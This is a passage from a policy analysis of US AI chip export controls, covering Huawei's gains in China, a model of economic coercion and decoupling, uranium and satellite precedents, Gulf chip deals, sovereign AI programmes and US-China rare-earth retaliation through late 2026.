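Before the controls, Chinese companies that bought Huawei's chips could usually have bought better ones from Nvidia. The controls took away the best alternatives to Huawei, and the Chinese government then restricted some of the remaining ones. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Analysts cited in its article *China's homegrown AI accelerators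 to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese companies to take nearly all of that market.

Beijing refused the H20, and it also limited imports of the much faster H200 after Washington approved it. McGuire argued in December 2025 that Beijing was refusing the H20 mainly to get permission to buy something better, but the later limits on the H200 count against this. Although Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, protecting Huawei's market explains both decisions more simply.

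Critics of the controls think this protected market will eventually produce a serious competitor. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a policy brief from early 2025, quotes SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel as saying that "China will win because of these restrictions long-term" unless AI has large effects soon. The technology writer Ben Thompson makes a similar argument.

Others reply that China was already committed to self-reliance and that the controls at most made it move faster. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei released CANN four years before the October 2022 rule. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier, according to Gregory Allen, a researcher whom ICLE cites.

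These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because American restrictions began before 2022. Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and ASML had never received permission to send China an EUV machine. A fair comparison would start before 2019. The chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. This is consistent with some acceleration, but it is weak evidence because the world's chip industry was also growing.

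Comparing products that a rule covered with similar products it did not cover would give better evidence. Memory is a promising case because Chinese companies could buy HBM from Samsung until the end of 2024. If controls speed up substitution, CXMT should have moved capacity to HBM faster after that date than its plans or the worldwide boom in demand would explain. The sixfold increase that SemiAnalysis expects during 2026 is some evidence for this, especially since ordinary memory was also in short supply and profitable, which gave CXMT a reason to keep making it. To be confident, a researcher would need CXMT's plans from before the ban and its actual production figures.

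If protection from Nvidia's competition encourages Chinese investment in chips, that investment should slow when Nvidia returns. The opening of H200 sales in January 2026 did not test this, because too few H200s arrived for Chinese chipmakers to face that competition.

Extra demand can't do much to raise Huawei's output in the short run. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by August 2026, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted it could not keep up with orders. More customers will raise prices and profits long before they raise production. The controls have probably sped up software development the most, since developers can rewrite their programs for Ascend without waiting for a factory or a lithography machine.

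### Controls on chips and controls on tools

A ban on finished chips affects the buyer within a year or two, as its existing chips become outdated. DeepSeek's founder said that his company's problem was never money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". A government can also undo a ban quickly, with a single change of licensing policy. The H200s that BIS had approved by May 2026 have about as much total computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce that year.

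Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work, because factories keep using the machines they already have. Several years can pass before a lack of new machines reduces chip output. But the effects also last longer, because China would have to either develop its own toolmaking industry or buy the machines, install them and learn to use them. Allen wrote that SMIC had planned to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, and that controls had held it to the low tens of thousands. Later estimates by SemiAnalysis suggest that SMIC's capacity has grown, but that its transistors remain far behind TSMC's. Tool controls seem to have limited the quality of Chinese chips more than their quantity.

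Thompson would strengthen the controls on chipmaking tools and drop those on chips, so that China would have less reason to build its own chip industry and more difficulty doing so. This would give up a large immediate advantage to remove an incentive whose effect is already limited when tool controls work. If Chinese factories cannot get the machines they need, shielding Huawei from American competition mostly raises the price of its chips. Shielding Chinese chipmakers is more dangerous when tool controls are weak, because they can then spend their profits on expansion. Governments that keep chip controls therefore have more reason to keep tool controls, including those on equipment for memory and stacking.

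### Growth inside and outside China

The regime holds against China as long as Chinese output, adjusted for quality, grows no faster than supply outside China. If both grow at the same rate, a constant delay can mean a constant ratio between them. At the pace of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip four years behind another is about one seventh as fast, which is roughly how the 950 compares with the B300.

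The condition seems to have held from 2025 to 2026. If all 800,000 chips that Huawei made in 2025 were 910Cs, they provided about 630,000 H100-equivalents, and the computing power of Huawei's output grew by a factor of 1.4. If a third were the older 910B, which is about half as fast, the factor was 1.7. McGuire calculated that 800,000 910Cs would be about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, which implies about 12.6 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is 1.8 times that. Nvidia therefore grew faster, but only slightly faster than Huawei's higher figure, and the comparison combines two sets of estimates, so it could easily be wrong.

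After 2026 the answer depends on which chips count. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM:

| Nvidia's output for each unit of Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Almost 200 | About 100 |
| Memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

From 2026 to 2028, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would grow about twice as fast as Nvidia's output, so by this measure the condition fails. But Huawei's total output might hardly grow. It will be 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, with help from foreign and slower memory, and Chinese HBM would support just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's output would roughly quadruple. China would fall further behind as its foreign memory ran out, even though its own industry was catching up from a very low level.

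Because that level is so low, China could grow faster than Nvidia for years before it came close to matching Nvidia's output. If the gap in arithmetic is 100 in 2028 and halves every two years, it will reach two, the invented minimum from the earlier examples, in about 2039. Epoch AI also considers a much larger expansion of Chinese memory production, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia's output doubled every year after 2028, the gap in 2030 would be about 27. If the gap then kept shrinking as fast as it had since 2028, it would reach two around 2034.

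These dates depend as much on Nvidia's output as on Huawei's. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, for example because data centres could not get enough electricity, the gap would already be down to about seven in 2030.

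## Third countries that reduce their dependence

China sped up its search for substitutes after the United States restricted chip exports to it. Countries that can still buy American chips may look for alternatives too, if they expect Washington to use their dependence against them. The controls depend on these countries to prevent resale, and a country that can get its computing power elsewhere has less reason to help.

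Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this kind of choice in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. They apply the model mainly to finance, where the United States can shut foreign banks out of services they need. They find that a dominant country can lose its power by using it too freely.

### How the model works

In the simplest version, one dominant country supplies a financial service, such as a payment system, to banks in many identical countries. Each bank can combine this service with a similar domestic one. The global service works better the more banks around the world use it, and a domestic service works better the more local banks use it.

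Each government first taxes or subsidises its own banks' use of the two services. It can't change these policies later, because a financial system takes years to build. The dominant country then makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bank must pay money and adjust how much it uses each service, or lose access to the global one.

Let *V* be what a bank earns with access, *T* the cost of meeting the demands, and *L* what it earns without access. It accepts if:

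*V* − *T* ≥ *L*

Economists call this a participation constraint, and *L* is the bank's outside option. The dominant country's power is the gap between *V* and *L*, which is the most it can demand. It can widen the gap by making its own service more valuable or by making banks worse off without it. The dominant country therefore presses banks to use less of the home service, which keeps that service small and inefficient.

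### Why countries leave, and how restraint can keep them

The other governments foresee that the dominant country will take the whole gap, leaving them with only their outside option, however good the global service is. Using the global service also draws business away from the home service, which makes that outside option worse. Each country's best policy is therefore to subsidise the home service and ban the global one. When every country does so, the network breaks up and the dominant country can no longer use it to threaten others.

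Suppose a country earns 100 with the American service. Without it, the country earns 60 if it has built up an alternative and 40 if it has not. The United States can demand 60 from an unprepared country, leaving that country with 40. If the country instead bans the American service in advance, it secures 60 and the United States gets nothing. But if the United States could commit to demanding only 20, the country would keep using the service and earn 80, and the United States would collect 20.

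Clayton and colleagues prove that if the dominant country commits to taking a small enough share of what buyers earn with access, both sides do better than they would after a complete break. They see international organisations as one way to make such a commitment. A promise alone would be less convincing, because the dominant country gains by breaking it once others have become dependent.

Countries also leave the global service more readily than is best for the world as a whole. Each one ignores that its departure makes the service less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to leave too. In the simple version, every country would be better off if none could make threats and none had to guard against them.

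The paper describes complete decoupling as an extreme result. In the general version of its model, countries shift away from the dominant supplier without necessarily abandoning it. Where one firm's purchases don't affect other firms' productivity or prices, a government's best policy is not to intervene.

### What fits chips and what does not

Nvidia's software resembles a payment network, since it becomes more useful as more developers write for it. Alternative chips also take years to develop, so a country has to start before it knows whether it will need them.

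The model's assumption that every country can make a decent alternative at home fits less well here, because almost none can make frontier chips. If the country in the example could earn only 10 with its own products, it would be foolish to ban American ones, even if Washington took most of the benefit. Its realistic alternative is another foreign supplier, above all China. The model has only one dominant country, and the paper leaves competition between several to future research.

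Unlike a bank, which can lose access to a payment system overnight, a data centre can keep running the chips it already has after new supplies are cut off. A buyer that fears a cut-off can therefore protect itself for a few years by buying more American chips now, rather than fewer.

Another assumption in the model is that anyone with access can buy as much as they want at a constant price. During the shortage of 2026, Nvidia could sell a rejected customer's chips to someone else, so Washington lost little by refusing a buyer, and threats to leave gave buyers little leverage. More factory capacity would strengthen the buyers' position.

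Finally, the United States mostly wants chip buyers to accept conditions such as preventing resale and limiting their dealings with China. A country that does little resale or business with China gives up little by agreeing, and it keeps most of the benefit of access. This is probably the main reason to expect less decoupling in chips than the simple model implies.

### Why a small second supplier matters

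A country's power also depends on how much of the supply it controls, and the relationship is far from proportional. Suppose a buyer divides its spending among several foreign suppliers. Let *σ* be the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers can more easily replace one supplier's product with another's. If suppliers with a share *w* of that spending cut the buyer off, the cost of obtaining the same useful input is multiplied by:

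(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*σ* − 1))

The second column below uses this formula with *σ* = 5. The third is for a buyer that also makes some of what it needs, which the paper's full measure allows. It uses the paper's assumption that the elasticity between home and foreign products is half the elasticity among foreign ones. The last column uses 1.78, the paper's value for financial services.

| Share of foreign supply cut off | *σ* = 5, no home supply | *σ* = 5, a fifth of spending on home products | *σ* = 1.78, no home supply |
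|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 47 |

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods, which gives slightly lower figures than 5 would. The difference between goods and finance helps explain why they find that American power relies heavily on financial services, while China's comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

Clayton and colleagues calculate a supplier's power by taking the logarithm of the buyer's cost increase, weighting it by the input's share of the buyer's spending, and allowing for profits reacting more strongly than costs. With *σ* = 5 and no home supply, a producer that spends 2% of its budget on chips would lose about 6% of its profits if it lost 95% of its supply, 3.8% if it lost 85%, and 1.4% if it lost half. A dominant supplier whose share falls from 95% to 85% therefore loses more than a third of its power.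 Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries can gain much security by shifting a small part of their spending, without breaking up trade more broadly.

This conclusion needs a qualification for chips, because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve the buyer at their old prices. A Chinese company with a tenth of the world market could perhaps do this for one small country, but not for many countries at once. Huawei cannot even fill its Chinese orders. A second supplier therefore weakens American power over a single buyer sooner than over all buyers together.

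### Uranium enrichment after 1974

The United States was once the only non-communist supplier of enriched uranium, the fuel for most nuclear reactors. *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange, 1986), by a lawyer who had advised the uranium industry, describes how the country lost that position.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the three American uranium enrichment plants, began requiring customers to sign long-term contracts years before delivery. According to GAO, customers who would first need fuel by mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. By that summer the Commission had contracts for reactors totalling 323,000 megawatts, according to an official's account held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The three plants could supply no more than this even after a planned $1.5 billion upgrade, so the Commission stopped taking new orders.

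Montange argues that the closure forced foreign governments to develop their own plants. Two European groups, Eurodif and Urenco, became the main competitors. France owned more than half of Eurodif, and Spain, Italy, Belgium and Iran held the rest. Urenco belonged to Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. In 1998 and early 1999, the privatised American programme, USEC, won about 41% of new long-term sales, Urenco 31% and Eurodif 19%, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

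The closure explains only part of this fall from a monopoly to 41%. The three governments behind Urenco had agreed to work together in 1970, and Eurodif dates from 1973, so neither group began as a response to the closed order book. American officials also got their demand forecasts wrong by a factor of about ten, and they had promised to pay for over $1 billion of electricity that the plants never used. By 1985 the non-communist world could enrich almost twice as much uranium as it needed, and about three quarters of the excess capacity was American. An unfavourable exchange rate made American prices even less competitive. Montange thinks that the monopoly might have ended anyway and that American policy hastened its end.

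Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* points to two later causes: failed American work on centrifuges and lasers, and a 20-year deal to buy uranium from Soviet weapons. E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry’s US revival* adds a third, the collapse in demand after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The last large American enrichment operations closed in 2013.

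The closure was not an act of coercion either. A document in the Ford Library shows that officials had told Congress a year earlier roughly when they would reach their contracting limit. The case therefore supports the part of the model in which buyers invest because they doubt future supply, but it is not evidence of how they react to political demands. President Ford's advisers understood the damage to the country's reputation. Another Ford Library document lists, among their agreed aims, building new capacity so that other countries would see the United States as "a reliable supplier". By the same logic, the chip shortage of 2026 could drive buyers to look for other suppliers even if Washington never threatened them.

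### Satellites without American parts

In 1998, after American companies had allegedly helped China investigate two failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons exports. The change took effect in March 1999 and also covered parts, so a European satellite with American components could not go to China for launch without American permission.

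The French company Alcatel Space responded in 2002 by offering satellites it described as "ITAR-free", and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. The parts maker Com Dev also reduced its reliance on American suppliers because licences took too long, according to a company representative quoted in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

The American market share fell, but by how much depends on the measure. Via Satellite (2000) counted contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, while Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, discusses shares of manufacturing revenue:

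| Measure | Before the change | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contracts | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (January–July 2000) | – |
| Manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) | 69% (2013) |

TerraDaily reports a share of 45% for all of 2000, compared with a ten-year average of 75%, and cites both European competition and export controls as causes.

Hoffner thinks people have exaggerated the effect of the rules. The American share reached 69% in 2013, when the strict rules still applied. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, so many of the satellites in the 1996–1998 figure were ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also under ITAR. The decline also coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar.

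The timing objection is weaker against the contract figures, which fell within about a year of the change, though a few months of orders for very expensive products can be misleading. The dot-com collapse would have lowered the American *share* only if the operators that failed had bought mainly from American makers, which is plausible because both operators were American. The best evidence for Hoffner's view is that the lost share had returned by 2013, two years after a former head of American export controls called it "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

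The State Department found that the most profitable ITAR-free satellite model, by then made by Thales Alenia Space, contained American parts whose makers had never obtained licences. Thales gave up the product line, and its officials blamed American efforts to bring every component under ITAR, according to SpaceNews.

Eurodif and Urenco lasted because they had their own plants and government owners, while the satellite makers still depended on American parts. A European or Indian company that designed its own AI chip would be more like the satellite makers, since it would need TSMC's factories and American design software. A complete Chinese supply chain would be more like Urenco because it would have its own factories.

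### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

Buyers of American AI learned in June 2026 how quickly they could lose access. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

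The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos on 26 June, and foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

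The department had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The lack of criteria may matter more than the 19 days without Fable to a government weighing its dependence on American technology, because that government could not tell what it would have to do to keep its access.

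The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese developer Sakana promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The competitors' marketing may well have been a response, but building a model takes longer than a day or two, so the projects must have started earlier.

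Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rose from under 2% of traffic on the service OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026, according to the same source. These figures appeared less than three weeks after the directive, so the directive can explain little of the rise.

A hosted model fits the theory of Clayton and colleagues better than a chip does, because its supplier can withdraw it immediately. Alternatives to a hosted model are also much easier to get. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a government could run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work on its own infrastructure for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training a frontier model costs billions. But the alternatives are weaker for some purposes. In a British and American test published in July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi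 K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. China could also stop releasing its best models.

A country that runs its own models needs its own chips, and the best ones are American. The directive may therefore have reduced dependence on American models while increasing demand for American chips.

### Chip deals in the Gulf

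The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have moved closer to the United States. The UAE reached an agreement with Washington in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership later that year. CSIS's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance* reports that the United States then approved sales of advanced chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

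The US considered letting the UAE import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to the think tank CEPA. That is at least ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE through 2027. Officials focused on where the chips would be, who would operate them and what the UAE would owe in return. CEPA compares such bargains to agreements on military bases.

The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. In the model, a dominant country would ask for such limits because a buyer with fewer Chinese suppliers has a worse outside option. But a government worried only about chips leaking to China would ask for them too, so the limits don't show which motive mattered more.

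CSIS proposes that buyers of advanced chips be required to settle their exports of AI services in dollars or dollar-backed digital currencies. The deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia contain no such terms. Adding them would use chip access for an aim unrelated to keeping chips from China, and buyers would have reason to expect further demands. In the model, this kind of pressure leads countries to decouple.

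### Sovereign compute programmes

Many governments now pay for AI infrastructure at home, often under the name "sovereign AI". *Sovereign by necessity?* compares several programmes as of mid-2026:

| Buyer | Main elements | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested since early 2024, Falcon models, planned 5-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions |
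| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned, 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American rules on technology |
| EU | €200 billion investment target, four or five "gigafactories" | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
| India | Sarvam models for Indian languages, a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Foreign money and chips |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing capacity | Global supply chains |

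Each European gigafactory would have about 100,000 processors, and all of them together would have fewer than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single American data centre. India has chosen a cheaper goal and is using its models in health care and education instead of trying to match the most capable systems. Unlike the Europeans, it has little to lose if its models stay a generation behind.

None of the five programmes is described as relying on Chinese chips, but these countries have taken up Chinese models more readily than chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Qwen. The difference is unsurprising, since Huawei has few chips to spare and anyone can download Qwen.

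Sovereign AI programmes have changed who owns and operates the computers more than who makes the chips. About 70% of the sovereign AI projects in a CNAS index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A domestic data centre gives a government more control over its data and protects it if an American cloud company withdraws. But the data centre will need new chips within a few years, which will restore the US government's leverage.

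The history of satellite navigation suggests that some governments will pay for independence, even from an ally. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with the United States for decades. China and Russia also have their own systems, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars. The comparison with chips is limited because Europe already knew how to build satellites but doesn't know how to make frontier chips.

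### The five countries named in November 2026

The five countries that BIS singled out in its November 2026 rule (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) have had little time to respond. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the measure within a day of its announcement. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that data centres could become more expensive and that American cloud providers could gain from their exemption.

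CSIS notes that Malaysia and Thailand had already signed trade agreements that require them to align with American export controls. In return, Malaysia was to get easier defence trade and preferential licensing. Washington may have had good evidence of diversion through both countries, but their governments have now seen that an agreement does not protect them from new restrictions. This makes the next agreement less valuable to them and to other governments considering one.

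It is too soon after the rule to know whether any of the five countries will reduce its dependence. Their companies will probably first seek licences or American partners, because both are quicker than switching to another kind of chip. American ownership would maintain the supply of chips but send more of the profit abroad, so local data centre operators have the strongest reason to lobby for alternatives.

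The same rule restored earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster. One of these groups includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so the Gulf deals still depend on American officials approving each licence.

### When a buyer stays

The basic model leaves out the possibility that Washington cuts off a country that has met every demand. Let *q* be the chance of this, and let *H* be what the country would earn if it built up an alternative in advance instead of relying on American chips. The country does better by relying on them if (1 − *q*)(*V* − *T*) + *qL* is at least *H*. As long as access is worth more than the alternative, this means:

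*q* ≤ (*V* − *T* − *H*) / (*V* − *T* − *L*)

With the figures used earlier (*V* = 100, *H* = 60, *L* = 40), the limits are:

| Situation | Highest chance of a cut-off the buyer would accept |
|---|---|
| American demands cost 20 | 50% |
| American demands cost 30 | 33% |
| Demands cost 20, and a better alternative raises *H* to 70 | 25% |
| Demands cost 20, and a partial fallback raises *L* to 55 | 80% |

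The last row does not include the cost of the fallback, which might be a small domestic data centre running open-weight models. A country with a fallback has less to fear from a cut-off, so it can tolerate more risk and keep buying American chips. The fallback also reduces the United States' leverage, because the most it could demand falls from 60 to 45.

Washington can lower *q* by publishing the grounds on which it would cut off a buyer, giving notice before new restrictions, and letting countries that follow the rules keep their access. It could still punish diversion. Accepting partial fallbacks would reduce its bargaining power somewhat, but most buyers can meet a demand to prevent resale fairly easily, so the United States could give up much of that power and still get the cooperation required for the controls to work.

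## Retaliation with rare earths and the limits it sets

A third country that dislikes American conditions can look for another supplier. China can also retaliate against the United States, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In 2025 it used this position to get the United States to suspend one of its controls.

### Why refining gives China leverage

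*Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) puts China's share of rare-earth mining at more than 60% and its share of processing capacity at 90%. If processing output is proportional to capacity, roughly three quarters of the ore mined elsewhere goes to China for refining. Beijing can therefore restrict the world's supply by limiting its own exports, wherever the ore was mined.

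China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in radio-frequency chips and power electronics. American weapons depend on rare-earth magnets that domestic suppliers cannot replace in the short term.

Natalucci and Rebucci concede that withholding rare earths cannot directly hurt the firms central to the American lead in technology. A shortage would mostly hurt arms makers and other manufacturers. These companies gain little from chip controls, so they have reason to lobby against controls that provoke Beijing.

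China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and later restricted graphite and rare-earth extraction technology. In December 2024, the day after BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### The exchange of 2025

The next round began on 2 April 2025, when President Trump announced an increase that brought the tariff on Chinese goods to 54%. Two days later China put a 34% tariff on American goods and began requiring licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths. They include dysprosium and terbium, which Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls critical for the magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Within ten days the American tariff had reached 145% and the Chinese tariff 125%. Negotiators cut both in May,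 but China kept the licence requirement, and American manufacturers still had trouble getting supplies.

Huawei and other firms on the Entity List had kept buying American technology through unlisted subsidiaries. On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that BIS would add together the stakes of different listed firms, so a company owned 30% by one and 25% by another would be covered.

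China responded on 9 October with six announcements, its most comprehensive export controls so far. It added five more rare earths to its control list, along with processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does for chips under its foreign direct product rule. Beijing had probably prepared the six regulations before the Affiliates Rule came out, since ten days is very little time to write and coordinate them. If so, the rule explains when China announced the controls better than it explains what they covered.

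Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Over the following days China suspended its October measures and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for about a year. Neither side repealed its measures, and under the terms of the American suspension the Affiliates Rule would take effect again on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again.

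Each government had shelved its newest measures and kept most of its older ones, so the subsidiary loophole in the chip controls stayed open. BIS estimated that the suspension would save companies only 245 licence applications in a year, but that figure excludes sales that exporters would have dropped rather than apply for a licence.

### The argument for mutual deterrence

Natalucci and Rebucci, economists at the Andersen Institute, compare the situation to nuclear deterrence. Each country can do the other serious economic damage, so neither uses its full power. Even the weaker side can deter the other if it can credibly threaten enough damage. They expect several years of "unstable stability", in which disputes escalate and then end in partial retreats.

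They contrast three predictions of this theory with what should happen if only the United States had real leverage:

| Subject | If only the United States has leverage | If both countries have it | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | China gives way | Both escalate with comparable force | China matched American steps in April and October 2025 |
| Retreat | China's retaliation is only symbolic | Both stand down but keep their legal powers | The suspensions after Busan |
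| Company statements | Companies discuss only American controls | Companies discuss Chinese controls too | Mentions in earnings calls |

The events of 2025 fit the theory, but Natalucci and Rebucci published it in August 2026, when they already knew what had happened. The prediction about retreat is also hard to prove wrong, since almost any outcome between full decoupling and the repeal of all the rules would fit it.

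From 2019 to late 2024, American technology restrictions dominated mentions of export controls on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. Chinese rare-earth restrictions then became prominent, and by the end of 2025 the two shares of mentions were less than ten percentage points apart.

These data show that companies took the Chinese controls seriously, which is evidence against calling them symbolic. They can't show that the controls changed any decision in Washington, because executives would discuss a costly shortage whether or not it deterred anyone. Shares of mentions are also a poor measure of harm, because the difference would shrink if companies got used to the American rules and talked about them less. Better evidence would be a record of controls that American officials had ready and then withheld for fear of losing mineral supplies. Natalucci and Rebucci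 mention one possible case, planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telecoms firms, which the administration dropped after Busan.

### Whether chip concessions were the price of the truce

The United States relaxed several technology controls in 2025, but they should not all be counted as concessions for rare earths. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the clearest such concession, because it matched China's suspension in timing and length. The lifting of restrictions on chip-design software, reportedly in return for minerals, is another likely one.

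Natalucci and Rebucci also count the repeal of "a Biden-era provision", probably the AI Diffusion Rule. This example is less convincing, because the rule's caps did not apply to China, and American companies and partner governments also wanted them removed.

Licensed sales of Nvidia chips are the most doubtful case of rare earths forcing a US concession. Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had their own reasons for wanting the sales. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which would be odd if it had bargained for them. It may have wanted the option to buy without wanting many chips, but the sales are still weak evidence that rare earths changed US policy.

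### The suspensions run out

The events of November 2026 are a fairer test of the theory because they came after its publication. On 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced an extension of the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on 5 November, five days before the Affiliates Rule would have returned. China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls on 9 November, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). It also extended its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

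A week later, BIS released the remote-access rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response, so they had evidently accepted the risk.

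China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

Beijing had an easy way to carry out that threat. Its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end on 27 November, so it could have restored the ban by doing nothing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. Instead, it extended the suspension for two months on 24 November, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A researcher at a Chinese trade institute called the extension a sign of goodwill.

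At the start of December the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users (2024) | In force |
| Chinese controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
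| American Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| American remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force |

### What the summit produced

The Shenzhen meeting settled none of this. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the two sides agreed to plan a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a framework they had already announced in May. China's official account mentioned neither rare earths nor chip controls. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs or technology.

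BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is more positive, reporting an agreement on basic AI safety measures and talks on about $60 billion of tariff reductions. The tariff figure may not be new. According to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026), the two governments had agreed in September to discuss reciprocal cuts on $30 billion of goods. Counting both directions would give $60 billion. Reuters expected the leaders to renew the truce at the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

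### Whether deterrence worked

The events of November 2026 appear to fit the theory that only the United States has leverage. Washington tightened its controls, and China protested and then extended a concession. Beijing had also only protested in June, when the Commerce Department moved to close loopholes in the chip rules (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)), and in October, when Washington told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

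Deterrence may have worked to some extent. Lutnick's warning of a trade war suggests that fear of retaliation helped delay action on chip diversion from May to November, and Chinese companies could keep renting chips in the meantime.

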